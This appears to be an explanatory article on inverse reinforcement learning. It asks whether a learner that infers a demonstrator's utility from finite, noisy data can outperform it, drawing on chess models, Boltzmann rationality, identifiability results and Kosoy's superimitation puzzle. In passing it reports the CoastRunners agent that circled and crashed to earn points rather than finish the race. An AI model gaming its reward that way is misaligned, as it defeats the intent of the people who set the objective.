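# Outperforming a Demonstrator by Inferring Its Utility from Finite Data

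## What is the difference between imitating behaviour and imitating values?

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the learner acquires a skill by observing a demonstrator who already has it. The learner can copy what the demonstrator does, or it can work out what the demonstrator wants and pursue that. A learner that pursues what the demonstrator wants might serve the demonstrator's aims better than the demonstrator does.

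An amateur chess player might want to win but sometimes leave the queen where the opponent can capture it. A learner that faithfully copies the player's moves will make the same mistake. A learner that infers from the games that the player wants to win, and then searches for winning moves, may avoid it.

Maia-2 is a faithful copy of this kind. It is a neural network that predicts the move a chess player of a given rating would make in a given position, mistakes included. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. A blunder here is a move that lowers the player's winning probability by more than 10 percentage points. The network chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions at settings below 1200 and in 89.4% at settings from 1800 to 1999. The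 researchers picked the positions for this contrast, so the figures do not describe ordinary games. When they retrained only the network's final layer to predict the best move, the figure for the lowest settings rose to 82.8%. The network already had most of the chess knowledge it needed, but it played badly at those settings because its training had rewarded it for matching weak players.

The original Maia came from the same change of target. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained it to predict the move a human will play rather than the move a program should play. They trained each version on 12 million human games, and note that the same number of games is enough to take Leela, an engine that learns by playing itself, from random moves to superhuman strength. Letting Maia search ahead, which makes an engine stronger, lowered its accuracy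 at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) used a single network design both to predict human moves and to play well. Trained on human games, it predicts a record 57.1% of human moves. Used in Leela, it added over 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish, the perennial champion engine, in tournaments.

The mimic and the champion differ in their objectives. The champion's objective comes from the rules of chess, but a learner that imitates values has to infer one from play that contains blunders.

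### Policies and utilities

The standard setting for this problem is the Markov decision process, a model of acting step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward for each step and a discount factor γ, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the opponent's reply helps determine the next state. The reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

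A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A utility function scores outcomes by how much someone values them, and reward is its per-step form. Expected utility is the average score over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. For a policy π and a reward function R, the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) and most of the literature write it as an expected sum of discounted rewards:

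J(π | R) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards that R assigns along the way. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state.

Behavioural cloning does not use the reward function R. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes the usual method, which treats every recorded state-action pair as a training example and fits the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same recordings to look for a reward function that would explain them. An ordinary optimiser then searches for the policy that scores best on that function.

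Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give three situations that favour inferring values over imitating behaviour: the learner must outperform people, transfer to new environments, or be interpretable. Chess gives an example of transfer. If the pieces on the back rank are shuffled before the game, a learner that copies a player's moves has few relevant examples to use, but the goal of winning is unchanged.

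### Noise and bias

A learner can't infer utility from actions without assuming something about how the demonstrator chooses actions based on its utility. If the learner assumes that a chess player plays perfectly, it will treat a lost queen as evidence that the player wanted to lose it. The usual fix is to assume that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × utility). The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses the better option.

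Suppose a player cares only about winning and must choose between a move that wins 60% of the time and one that wins 50%. The difference in utility is 0.1. At β = 0 the player chooses each move half the time. At β = 10 the odds in favour of the better move are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, so the player chooses it 73% of the time. At β = 50 the player chooses it 99.3% of the time. The rule also makes large errors rarer than small ones, which is a large part of its appeal.

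Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls Boltzmann rationality the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from axioms. One axiom requires that the relative odds of two actions depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other actions are available. The axioms describe how an agent ought to choose, and people often don't choose this way.

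The model treats every mistake as noise, meaning random error that averages out over repeated choices. But people also have biases, which are systematic errors that repetition does not remove. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham et al., 2026) illustrates this with the Linda problem. People read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, however many people you ask, but it cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

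In chess, a noisy player only sometimes finds the better move, and a learner can infer from the frequencies which move the player values more. A biased player who takes every undefended pawn, even when it is a trap, makes the same error each time. A learner that assumes all errors are random will conclude that this player values pawns more than winning. This is an example of misspecification, where the learner has the wrong model of how the demonstrator chooses.

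*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) produced such a misreading in a small maze puzzle. An agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, but it uses a key on the first door before collecting the other keys, which permanently locks it out. People watching recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although the agent could no longer reach it. At that same moment, a Boltzmann model of the agent assigned less probability to the red gem and more to a yellow one, the only gem still reachable without keys. A helper relying on that model would be more likely to fetch the wrong gem. The paper's own model, which allows for short-sighted planning as well as slips, tracked human judgements closely across all 16 puzzles (a correlation of 0.87). The Boltzmann model, which accounts for slips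 reasonably well but bad plans poorly, did slightly better on puzzles where the agent only took a few false steps.

### What it means to outperform

Brown and colleagues judge a learner by the demonstrator's true reward function, R*. The learner outperforms the demonstrator if its policy has a higher expected return under R* than the demonstrations have on average. They assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise R*, perhaps unsuccessfully, and that the learner has no access to R*. The learner therefore cannot check during training how well its policy performs under R*.

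The definition rules out counting points as a substitute for measuring the demonstrator's utility, because points reflect that utility only as far as the demonstrator cares about them. *The Grandmaster*, in the London Review of Books, describes Magnus Carlsen, then the top-ranked player in classical, rapid and blitz chess, losing a surprising number of casual online games and dismissing them as failed experiments. A learner that won more of those games by playing safe openings might well do worse by Carlsen's own standards. Measures of move quality have the same weakness. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded the fastest online games from their data because players in those games often care more about the clock than about making good moves.

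Even money in poker is an imperfect measure of what a player wants, because players sometimes want to lose a hand. In the essay *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences*, Alice calls a bet against her opponent, Bob. She may want the money and believe that his hand is weak, or she may want to lose the money and believe that his hand is strong. The call is consistent with both explanations, so it constrains the combination of her beliefs and wishes, but neither one alone.

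An outside score can even move in the opposite direction from what it stands for. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a learning agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because crashing around in circles earned more points. Researchers still use such scores because, when the demonstrator is a person, the experimenters cannot see R* either. A learner that beats a person's score has outperformed that person only if the score matches what the person wanted.

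### Gain against error

The suboptimality gap measures how much a demonstrator's policy could be improved. It is the expected utility of the best available policy minus that of the demonstrator's policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses essentially this definition. The player with β = 10 chooses the better of the two moves 73.1% of the time, and so wins 57.3% of games from that position. The best policy wins 60%, so the gap is 2.7 percentage points.

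The size of this gap is meaningful only on a fixed scale. As Pitis notes, a utility function that represents a set of preferences is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying it by 100 or adding 7 to it leaves those preferences unchanged. Multiplying by 100 would still make the gap 100 times larger. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. Estimation error, the difference between the inferred utility and the true one, also needs a fixed scale, because two functions that differ only in scale represent the same preferences.

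The last quantity is the optimisation gain, the utility a learner adds by pursuing the demonstrator's goals more effectively than the demonstrator does. When both have the same moves available, this gain cannot exceed the suboptimality gap. In the two-move position, a learner that correctly infers which move the player values more, and always plays it, wins 60% of the time and gains the full 2.7 points.

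If the learner gets the order wrong, it plays the worse move every time and wins 50%, 7.3 points below the player it was watching. An exact clone of the player would still win 57.3%. The player's inconsistency makes it win less often than a learner that knows the better move, but also keeps it from playing the worse move every time. Smaller errors in the learner's estimates may not affect its choice. A learner that puts the two moves at 58% and 55% has both numbers wrong but still plays the better move. In this toy case, the learner outperforms the player on average only if its chance of identifying the better move is higher than the player's 73.1% chance of playing it.

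Larger problems have the same structure. The learner outperforms the demonstrator if the gain from better optimisation exceeds the loss from optimising an estimated utility that is not quite the demonstrator's.

### More data and a better demonstrator

Letting the learner watch more choices is different from giving it a more rational demonstrator, though both might seem to help it in much the same way.

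In the data limit, the number of observed choices grows without bound. If the learner watches the β = 10 player in the two-move position ten million times, the observed frequency of the better move settles very close to 73.1%. The learner then knows the player's behaviour there almost exactly, but the player is no better at chess, still wins 57.3% of the time, and still leaves a gap of 2.7 points. Mindermann and Armstrong analyse only this limit, by assuming that the learner already knows the demonstrator's policy perfectly.

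In the rationality limit, the demonstrator's behaviour approaches the best possible for its utility. If β rises from 10 to 50, the player wins 59.9% of the time, with a gap of less than a tenth of a point. Pitis proves that the return a Boltzmann-rational agent actually obtains never falls as β rises. The room for improvement would be just as small even if a learner saw only five choices by this stronger player.

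The confusion is easier to make when the demonstrator changes while the learner watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a demonstrator whose estimate of the reward converges on the truth over time while β stays fixed. Longer observation then gives the learner more data and a better-informed demonstrator, but not a perfectly rational one. Even with a correct estimate, the demonstrator keeps choosing worse options at a rate set by β, and this would end only if β grew without bound.

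*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) uses "superimitation" to mean pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does, and its author, Vanessa Kosoy, raises a puzzle about it. Kosoy supposes that a learner can infer the demonstrator's utility more or less perfectly only as the demonstrator approaches optimal behaviour, where nothing remains to improve. Short of that point, errors in the inferred utility might cancel the benefit of better optimisation. The puzzle concerns how close the demonstrator is to optimal rather than how much data the learner has, since Kosoy's learner receives the demonstrator's entire policy at the outset.

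## How is a utility function inferred from finitely many demonstrations?

Kosoy's learner starts with the demonstrator's entire policy. In practice, a learner has only a finite record of what the demonstrator did in particular situations, and must infer a utility function from it. The oldest method looks for the reward functions under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. Later methods allow for mistakes and use the frequency of each choice to estimate how strongly the demonstrator prefers it.

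### Rewards that make the behaviour optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the complete set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Suppose that reward depends only on the state, and that R lists the reward of every state. The demonstrator takes one particular action in each state. The matrix P₁ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under those actions, and Pₐ holds the same probabilities for some alternative action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus γ times the average value of the state that follows:

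V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix. Every action in a state earns the same immediate reward, so the demonstrator's action is optimal exactly when the next states it leads to are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives this condition from the standard equations for optimal behaviour. Substituting for V gives a set of inequalities for each alternative action:

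(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Infinitely many reward functions R satisfy all of these constraints, and each explains the behaviour perfectly. Doubling a solution gives another solution, and setting every reward to zero also works because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that separates the observed policy from the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find efficiently. This rule is a heuristic, since a demonstrator might be nearly indifferent between two actions and still always take the better one.

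Inconsistent choices cause a worse problem. Suppose a chess player meets the same position 100 times, playing move A 70 times and move B 30 times. An optimal player would never choose the worse move, so a learner that assumes optimality must conclude that the two moves are equally good, even though the player chose A more than twice as often. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that connects IRL with economists' models of sequential choice, relays a similar criticism of later margin-based methods. These methods require the demonstration to beat every alternative by a fixed amount under a single reward function, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal.

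### Turning choice frequencies into utilities

If the player is Boltzmann-rational, the frequencies carry information. The odds of A over B are exp(βU_A) / exp(βU_B), and taking logarithms gives

ln(P_A / P_B) = β(U_A − U_B)

The log-odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in their utilities multiplied by the rationality parameter. The maximum-likelihood estimate of this product is the value that makes the recorded choices most probable, which here is the value at which the predicted frequency of A matches the observed one. If the demonstrator chose A 70 times in 100, the estimate is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

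The standard error is 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of choices and p is the frequency of A. With these numbers it is 1/√21, or about 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.3. If the learner knows that β = 10, as for the player in the previous section, it can divide by 10 and estimate that move A wins 8.5 percentage points more often than move B, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many choices.

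Small samples can give absurd estimates. If all five choices the learner sees are A, for example, the log-odds that best fit them are infinite. Bayesian inference avoids this by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rewards before any observation, and updating it after each choice. The table shows estimates of β(U_A − U_B) with and without a prior. The prior used here is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.

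| Choices of A | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Standard error | Most probable value with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | undefined | 1.18 |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 7,000 of 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.85 |

The prior halves the estimate after five choices and makes almost no difference after 10,000.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to problems with many steps, where the utility of an action includes everything it leads to. They score an action by Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, and assume the demonstrator chooses it with probability proportional to exp(βQ*(s, a)). They also assume the demonstrator's policy stays the same over time, so the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each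 choice. Multiplying that product by a reward function's prior probability gives its posterior probability, up to a constant factor.

The result is a distribution over reward functions, which suits behaviour that has several good explanations. In one example, a demonstrator keeps returning to a state where its action may keep it there or move it to either of two other states. The demonstrator may value that state or one of the other two.

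The prior lets a researcher add knowledge that the demonstrations lack. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that favours rewards near zero if most states probably don't matter, and one with peaks at both extremes if a few states are goals. For simulated adventure games, they used a prior in which similar situations tend to have similar rewards. They also show that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs, because it returns the most probable reward function for an optimal demonstrator under a certain prior that favours small rewards.

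Computing the posterior over reward functions exactly is impractical, so "Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) samples from it with a random walk through the possible reward functions. The average of the samples estimates the posterior mean, and the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the learner's expected loss. The paper tests the method on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator had learned by trial and error but had not reached the optimal policy, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's and produced better policies. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, and neither demonstrator was exactly that, so it tolerated some misspecification in these tests.

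*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the same idea to whole sequences of decisions. When the outcome of each action is certain, the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Ramachandran and Amir's model calculates an action's value by assuming that the demonstrator makes no mistakes afterwards, whereas in the maximum-entropy model the later choices are noisy too.

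The maximum-entropy model also has a second interpretation, which matters for a learner that hopes to outperform. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the demonstrator as maximising

J(π | R) + H(π)/β

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random its choices are. The policy that maximises this sum is exactly the noisy one. So a player who chooses the better move 73% of the time may be trying to win and slipping, or may enjoy variety and be choosing perfectly. Both accounts predict the same games. If the player slips, a learner that always plays the better move serves the player's aims better. If the player enjoys variety, the suboptimality gap is zero and the learner can only do worse. No number of recorded choices will distinguish the two, so the learner has to assume that randomness is error.

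### What the demonstrations leave open

The log-odds formula contains β and the utility difference only as a product. An estimate of 0.85 for that product fits both a player with β = 10 choosing between moves 8.5 points apart and a player with β = 5 choosing between moves 17 points apart. Choices alone therefore determine neither the scale of the utility function nor its zero point. A learner choosing between the same two moves needs neither, because the same move is better whatever the scale and zero point. It does need the scale when it has to weigh the inferred utility against something else, such as a monetary cost.

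Reward shaping creates a subtler ambiguity. Suppose a demonstrator can walk through a left door into a blue room or through a right door into a red room. It values going through the left door at 1 and everything else at 0, so it tends to go left. Another reward function assigns −4 to going through the left door, 5 to being in the blue room and 0 to everything else. The totals are still 1 for left and 0 for right, so this function predicts the same behaviour, including the same noise.

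If the rooms are swapped, the left door is still worth 1 and the right door 0 under the demonstrator's real utility. Under the other function, the left door is worth −4 and the right door, which now leads to the blue room, is worth 5. A learner that inferred the other function would choose the wrong door after the swap, even though it would predict the demonstrator's original choices perfectly.

The general recipe is to pick any number ψ(s) for each state and define a new reward

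R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[ψ(s′)] − ψ(s)

where s′ is the next state. Whatever the formula adds on the way into a state, it subtracts again in that state. The additions cancel along any path, and every policy's total changes by the same amount. The expected value of ψ(s′) depends on where each action leads, so the cancellation fails when the environment changes.

Demonstrations also don't constrain the value of options the demonstrator never faced. If a chess player always loses before the endgame, their games contain little evidence of how they value endgames. This especially matters for a learner that plays better than its demonstrator, because it will reach positions the demonstrator rarely or never reached.

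More data from the same environment can show what the demonstrator does in rarely visited states, but it doesn't remove the other ambiguities. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward function. They prove that, in the maximum-entropy model, observing the same demonstrator under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can recover the reward up to a constant. The door example shows why a second discount factor helps. If the demonstrator cares half as much about the next step, the left door is still worth 1 under its real utility but −4 + 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 under the other function, so the two functions now predict different choices.

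### Watching the same demonstrator in several tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how many tasks a learner needs. A person has the same private reward function, θ, in every task, and each task adds its own known reward, R. In driving, θ might reward courtesy to other road users and R might reward parking successfully. A learner that knew only R might park neatly but box in the neighbouring cars. The person acts optimally for θ + R, and a demonstration shows how often that behaviour visits each state.

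If the learner can design the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. It fixes one reference state at zero and builds an environment in which the person starts in another state s and can stay or move to the reference state. Staying shows that θ(s) + R(s) is at least zero, and leaving shows that it is at most zero. The learner then changes R(s) and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values for θ(s) each time. Eleven demonstrations narrow a range from −1 to 1 to a width of less than 0.001. The number of demonstrations needed grows as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error in each reward. It doesn't grow with the number of states, because each demonstration tests all of them at once.

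The known reward R also fixes the scale of θ, because doubling θ would change how the person trades it off against R. Similarly, offering people money shows how much they value something else. Two candidates for θ produce the same behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant.

Usually the learner can't choose its tasks. In a second version of the problem, the tasks arrive in any order, even an adversarial one, and the learner proposes a policy for each. The person gives a demonstration only when the policy falls short of the best by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible values for θ and acts on its centre. Every mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner fits a new, smaller one around the rest. With d unknown rewards, this method makes at most

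2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

mistakes, however many tasks arrive. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1 that is about 1,065. Amin and colleagues also prove that any method must make a number of mistakes on the order of d log(1/ε) in the worst case. If the person shows only single trajectories, which are chance samples of the behaviour, their bound increases by a factor of about 1/ε².

The bound limits mistakes but does not guarantee that the learner discovers θ. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever without another mistake and still be unable to tell apart the many reward functions that explain it. The results also assume that the person never errs. With a Boltzmann-rational person, each step of the binary search would need many repetitions, especially near the point of indifference, where the person chooses almost at random. Because the demonstrations are optimal,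 a learner in this setting can match the person but never outperform them.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) allows for noisy choices. It assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known β, and that the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The learner picks from a fixed list of environments, such as versions of a robot task with different object weights or amounts of friction. It first cycles through all of them to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment would most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

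Villin and colleagues measure what can be learned from an environment by calculating how much the demonstrator's behaviour there would change if the reward changed slightly in a given direction. If the behaviour would not change, as with reward shaping, no number of demonstrations in that environment can distinguish the two rewards. In their experiments, choosing environments this way gave equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods.

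A learner may not need to fully identify the reward function before it moves to a new environment. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a partly identified reward function is guaranteed to transfer if the observed environments differ enough in where actions lead (formally, if their transition matrices are linearly independent).

### What the error rates measure

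Current theory gives precise rates at which several kinds of error shrink with more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study min-max IRL, which picks the reward function under which the demonstrator looks least suboptimal. Suboptimality here is the best achievable score, including the entropy bonus, minus the reward that the demonstrations earned. With unlimited data, this method is equivalent to maximum likelihood. With finite data, the two still agree if every action has a deterministic outcome. When outcomes are random, the min-max problem remains convex, so it has no false optima to get stuck in, but the maximum-likelihood problem may not be convex.

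The analysis assumes that the learner knows the environment and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With n independent trajectories, two errors shrink in proportion to 1/n. Earlier analyses had shown only a 1/√n rate for the first error, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If no such reward fits the demonstrator, the guarantee still holds relative to the best-fitting one.

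The first error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's trajectories and the learner's, which measures how badly the learner's model predicts what the demonstrator will do. A learner with zero error reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour, including its mistakes. The second is the squared error in the reward weights, which counts each direction of error by how strongly it affects behaviour. When outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can shrink this squared error faster than 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors. The error itself therefore shrinks as 1/√n, as it does for the 100 choices between A and B.

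An error in the reward that barely changes the predicted behaviour has little effect on how well the reward fits the demonstrations. Suppose the true log-odds between two options are 6 and the learner estimates 5. It underestimates the difference in utility by a sixth, but predicts that the demonstrator will choose the better option 99.3% of the time instead of 99.8%. In the two-door example, the learner predicts the original behaviour perfectly, but its reward function fails when the rooms swap places.

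Another way to handle shaping is to choose one representative from all the reward functions that fit, and measure the estimated reward's distance from it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses the representative with a least-squares rule. The learner first estimates the demonstrator's policy and then reconstructs the representative reward from it, and the paper analyses how errors in the first step affect the second. The data may be dependent observations from one continuous run of behaviour. Choosing a representative makes the target well defined, but it need not be the demonstrator's actual reward.

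Villin and colleagues use a measure closer to utility, which is how much the learner loses, by the demonstrator's true reward, in the worst of the available environments. Apart from logarithmic factors, this loss also falls as 1/n, regardless of the number of environments. But they measure it against the demonstrator's own noisy policy, which counts as optimal because the score includes an entropy bonus that rewards the noise. A learner with zero loss therefore does only as well on that score as the demonstrator would have done.

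A learner can match a demonstrator without knowing its utility. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their learner performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward. If reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from other cars, then two policies with the same average features earn the same reward whatever the weights. To outperform the demonstrator, a learner has to change those averages, perhaps by driving faster and closer to other cars, and the weights determine whether that is an improvement.

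Two utility functions can explain the same demonstrations equally well but imply very different attitudes to risk. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) assumes that the learner knows the reward, for instance an amount of money, and must infer how the demonstrator values different totals. Someone who already has €1,000 may gamble on winning €150, while someone with nothing would take a certain €50. When Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members how they would act in a small decision problem, 10 made choices that depended on how much they had already collected, which standard IRL models do not allow for. If the outcome of every action is certain, attitudes to risk don't affect behaviour, so a learner can't infer them.

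Even with random outcomes, demonstrations from one environment usually fit many utility functions, and some of these can be far from the demonstrator's own. Lazzati and Metelli construct a case where two utilities fit the demonstrations perfectly, yet a policy that is almost optimal for one falls short of optimal by at least 1 under the other, on a scale where a single step can earn at most 1. Observing the demonstrator's optimal behaviour in every possible environment would identify the utility uniquely. With finite data, their method estimates a candidate utility's compatibility, which is how close to optimal the demonstrator's behaviour would be under that candidate. If the permitted error in this estimate is ε, the number of demonstrations needed to check one candidate grows as 1/ε², and their bound for checking many at once grows as 1/ε⁴.

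These results compare the learner with a demonstrator whose behaviour is treated as optimal. Kim and colleagues return to Ng and Russell's set of possible rewards, but require only that each demonstrator is within a declared distance ε of optimal. For example, suppose the learner knows that the player who chooses A 70% of the time falls at most 0.03 short of optimal. If A is better, the player loses 30% of the difference between the moves, so A can be better by at most 0.1. If B is better, the player loses 70% of the difference, so B can be better by at most 0.043. Without a model of how mistakes arise, the learner can't tell from the frequencies which move the player prefers.

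Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, since each one adds a constraint. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to its declared ε, on state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. If earlier demonstrators covered 20 state-action pairs and the new one spends 10% of its time on others, an ε below 0.1/20, or 0.005, guarantees that the set shrinks.

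They then bound how suboptimal the truly optimal policy can look under the remaining reward functions. One bound is small when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared errors are small. Another can be small without a near-optimal demonstrator if the group is varied enough. For example, if a demonstrator always picks option C and is known to fall at most 0.3 short of the best option, the learner can rule out any reward function that rates another option more than 0.3 above C, even though C may be a poor choice. With enough such constraints, the learner can narrow the set of possible reward functions without seeing good behaviour.

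Kim and colleagues also construct cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods retain a fixed error even as the error bound for their own method becomes arbitrarily small. Maximum likelihood tends to assign high reward to whatever demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes. Kim and colleagues' method can exclude the true reward if the declared values of ε are too small. Their theorems treat each demonstrator's average behaviour as known, so they account for the number of demonstrators but not for how many recorded choices each one must supply.

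Their measure of success also has a gap. An inferred reward passes if the truly optimal policy is optimal under it. A reward that is the same everywhere therefore passes, because it makes every policy optimal, but it gives a learner no reason to prefer the best policy to the worst. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and, like Ng and Russell, add further rules for choosing among the remaining rewards.

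## Does a demonstrator good enough to learn from leave room for improvement?

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a learner can narrow down a demonstrator's reward function without seeing good behaviour. Kosoy's puzzle about superimitation rests on the opposite assumption, that only a nearly perfect demonstrator reveals its utility function exactly. If that is right, a learner has little room to improve on any demonstrator whose utility function it can infer exactly.

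### Kosoy's argument

In a few sentences of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy argues that inferring the demonstrator's utility function is not enough for superimitation, and that the learner needs some separate advantage over the demonstrator. Kosoy presumes that inference becomes more or less perfect only as the demonstrator's agency (roughly, how effectively it pursues a goal) grows without bound, and at that limit the demonstrator already behaves optimally. At any finite level of agency, errors in the inferred utility might cancel the benefit of optimising better.

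The argument does not rule out improving on an imperfect demonstrator, because the errors might not cancel the gain. But it means that a theory of inference alone would not guarantee an improvement.

More data would not help, because the learner already has the complete policy. A chess player's policy specifies exactly how often the player would choose each move in every position, even in endgames the player never reaches. But the learner can't tell from the policy alone which choices reflect the player's goals and which are mistakes.

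Kosoy also wants to do more than remove the noise from the demonstrator's behaviour. According to Kosoy, mainstream IRL usually aims for behaviour that is as good as the demonstrator's, or better only because it is less noisy.

### Measuring agency

Kosoy's tentative definition of agency is the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM). It scores a policy by how complex a policy must be to pursue some goal equally well, compared with the complexity of the goal. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. If the learner already knows the demonstrator's beliefs about its environment, the score of a policy π is

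g₀(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

The minimum covers every policy π′ that earns at least as much expected utility under U as π does. It is therefore the length of the shortest program that serves U as well as the demonstrator does. K(U) is the length of the shortest description of U itself, and the maximum picks out the utility function with the largest difference between the two. (Strictly, the formula uses a supremum, because there may be no single best U.)

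Suppose that a full description of a demonstrator takes 10,000 bits. One candidate goal takes 500 bits to describe, and the shortest program that achieves it as well as the demonstrator does takes 3,000 bits. The goal's score is the difference, 2,500. The remaining 7,000 bits of the demonstrator's description describe quirks that don't help achieve the goal.

Useless explanations score about zero. A utility function that assigns maximum utility to doing exactly what the demonstrator does fits the behaviour perfectly, but it takes about 10,000 bits to describe, as many as the policy. A constant utility function takes almost no bits to describe, but so does a policy that maximises it. Mindermann and Armstrong used contrived utility functions like the first to argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal what an agent wants. Kosoy disagrees because the measure penalises such functions for their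 length.

The general version of the measure, g, also searches over the beliefs the demonstrator might hold. As with Alice's call in the poker example, beliefs and wishes can sometimes change together without changing any choice. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of probability and utility.

A policy's agency can exceed its complexity by at most a constant, so any policy that a computer can run has finite agency. Idealised agents such as AIXI have infinite agency. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones and maximises expected utility, which no computer could do. In Kosoy's framework, every real demonstrator therefore has finite agency, so errors in inferring its utility might cancel the gain.

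### From a policy to a utility function

Kosoy proposes inferring a demonstrator's utility function by taking the functions that maximize the formula or come close. At finite agency this choice can be arbitrary, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, up to a constant. If one goal scores 2,500 and another 2,490, switching languages could reverse their order. Kosoy expects the inferred utility to be stable for highly agentic policies but not for policies in general, since there is no standard way to ascribe a utility function to a rock.

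Gambles give a more familiar reason to think that a perfect demonstrator's utility is easier to infer. Suppose a perfectly rational chess player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. If a loss is worth 0 and a win is worth 1, the player must value a draw at 0.4. If the player makes mistakes of an unknown kind, the same indifference might come from misjudging the odds.

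But even a perfect demonstrator may not reveal everything about its utility. Kosoy conjectured that if two computable utility functions have the same optimal policy, they must agree locally, apart from scale and zero point. Frank_R, in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, asked whether a small change to the utility of outcomes far from the optimal policy would make this false. Kosoy replied that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". If the optimal policy never takes some action, setting the utility of everything after that action to zero leaves the same policy optimal.

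Kosoy listed several possible repairs, one of which was to let utility depend only on the agent's observations, not its actions. Another commenter then found a counterexample to that version. It uses two utility functions, 1 − 2⁻ᵏ and 1 − 3⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of good observations before the first bad one. Both increase with k, and in the commenter's example the same simple policy is optimal for both.

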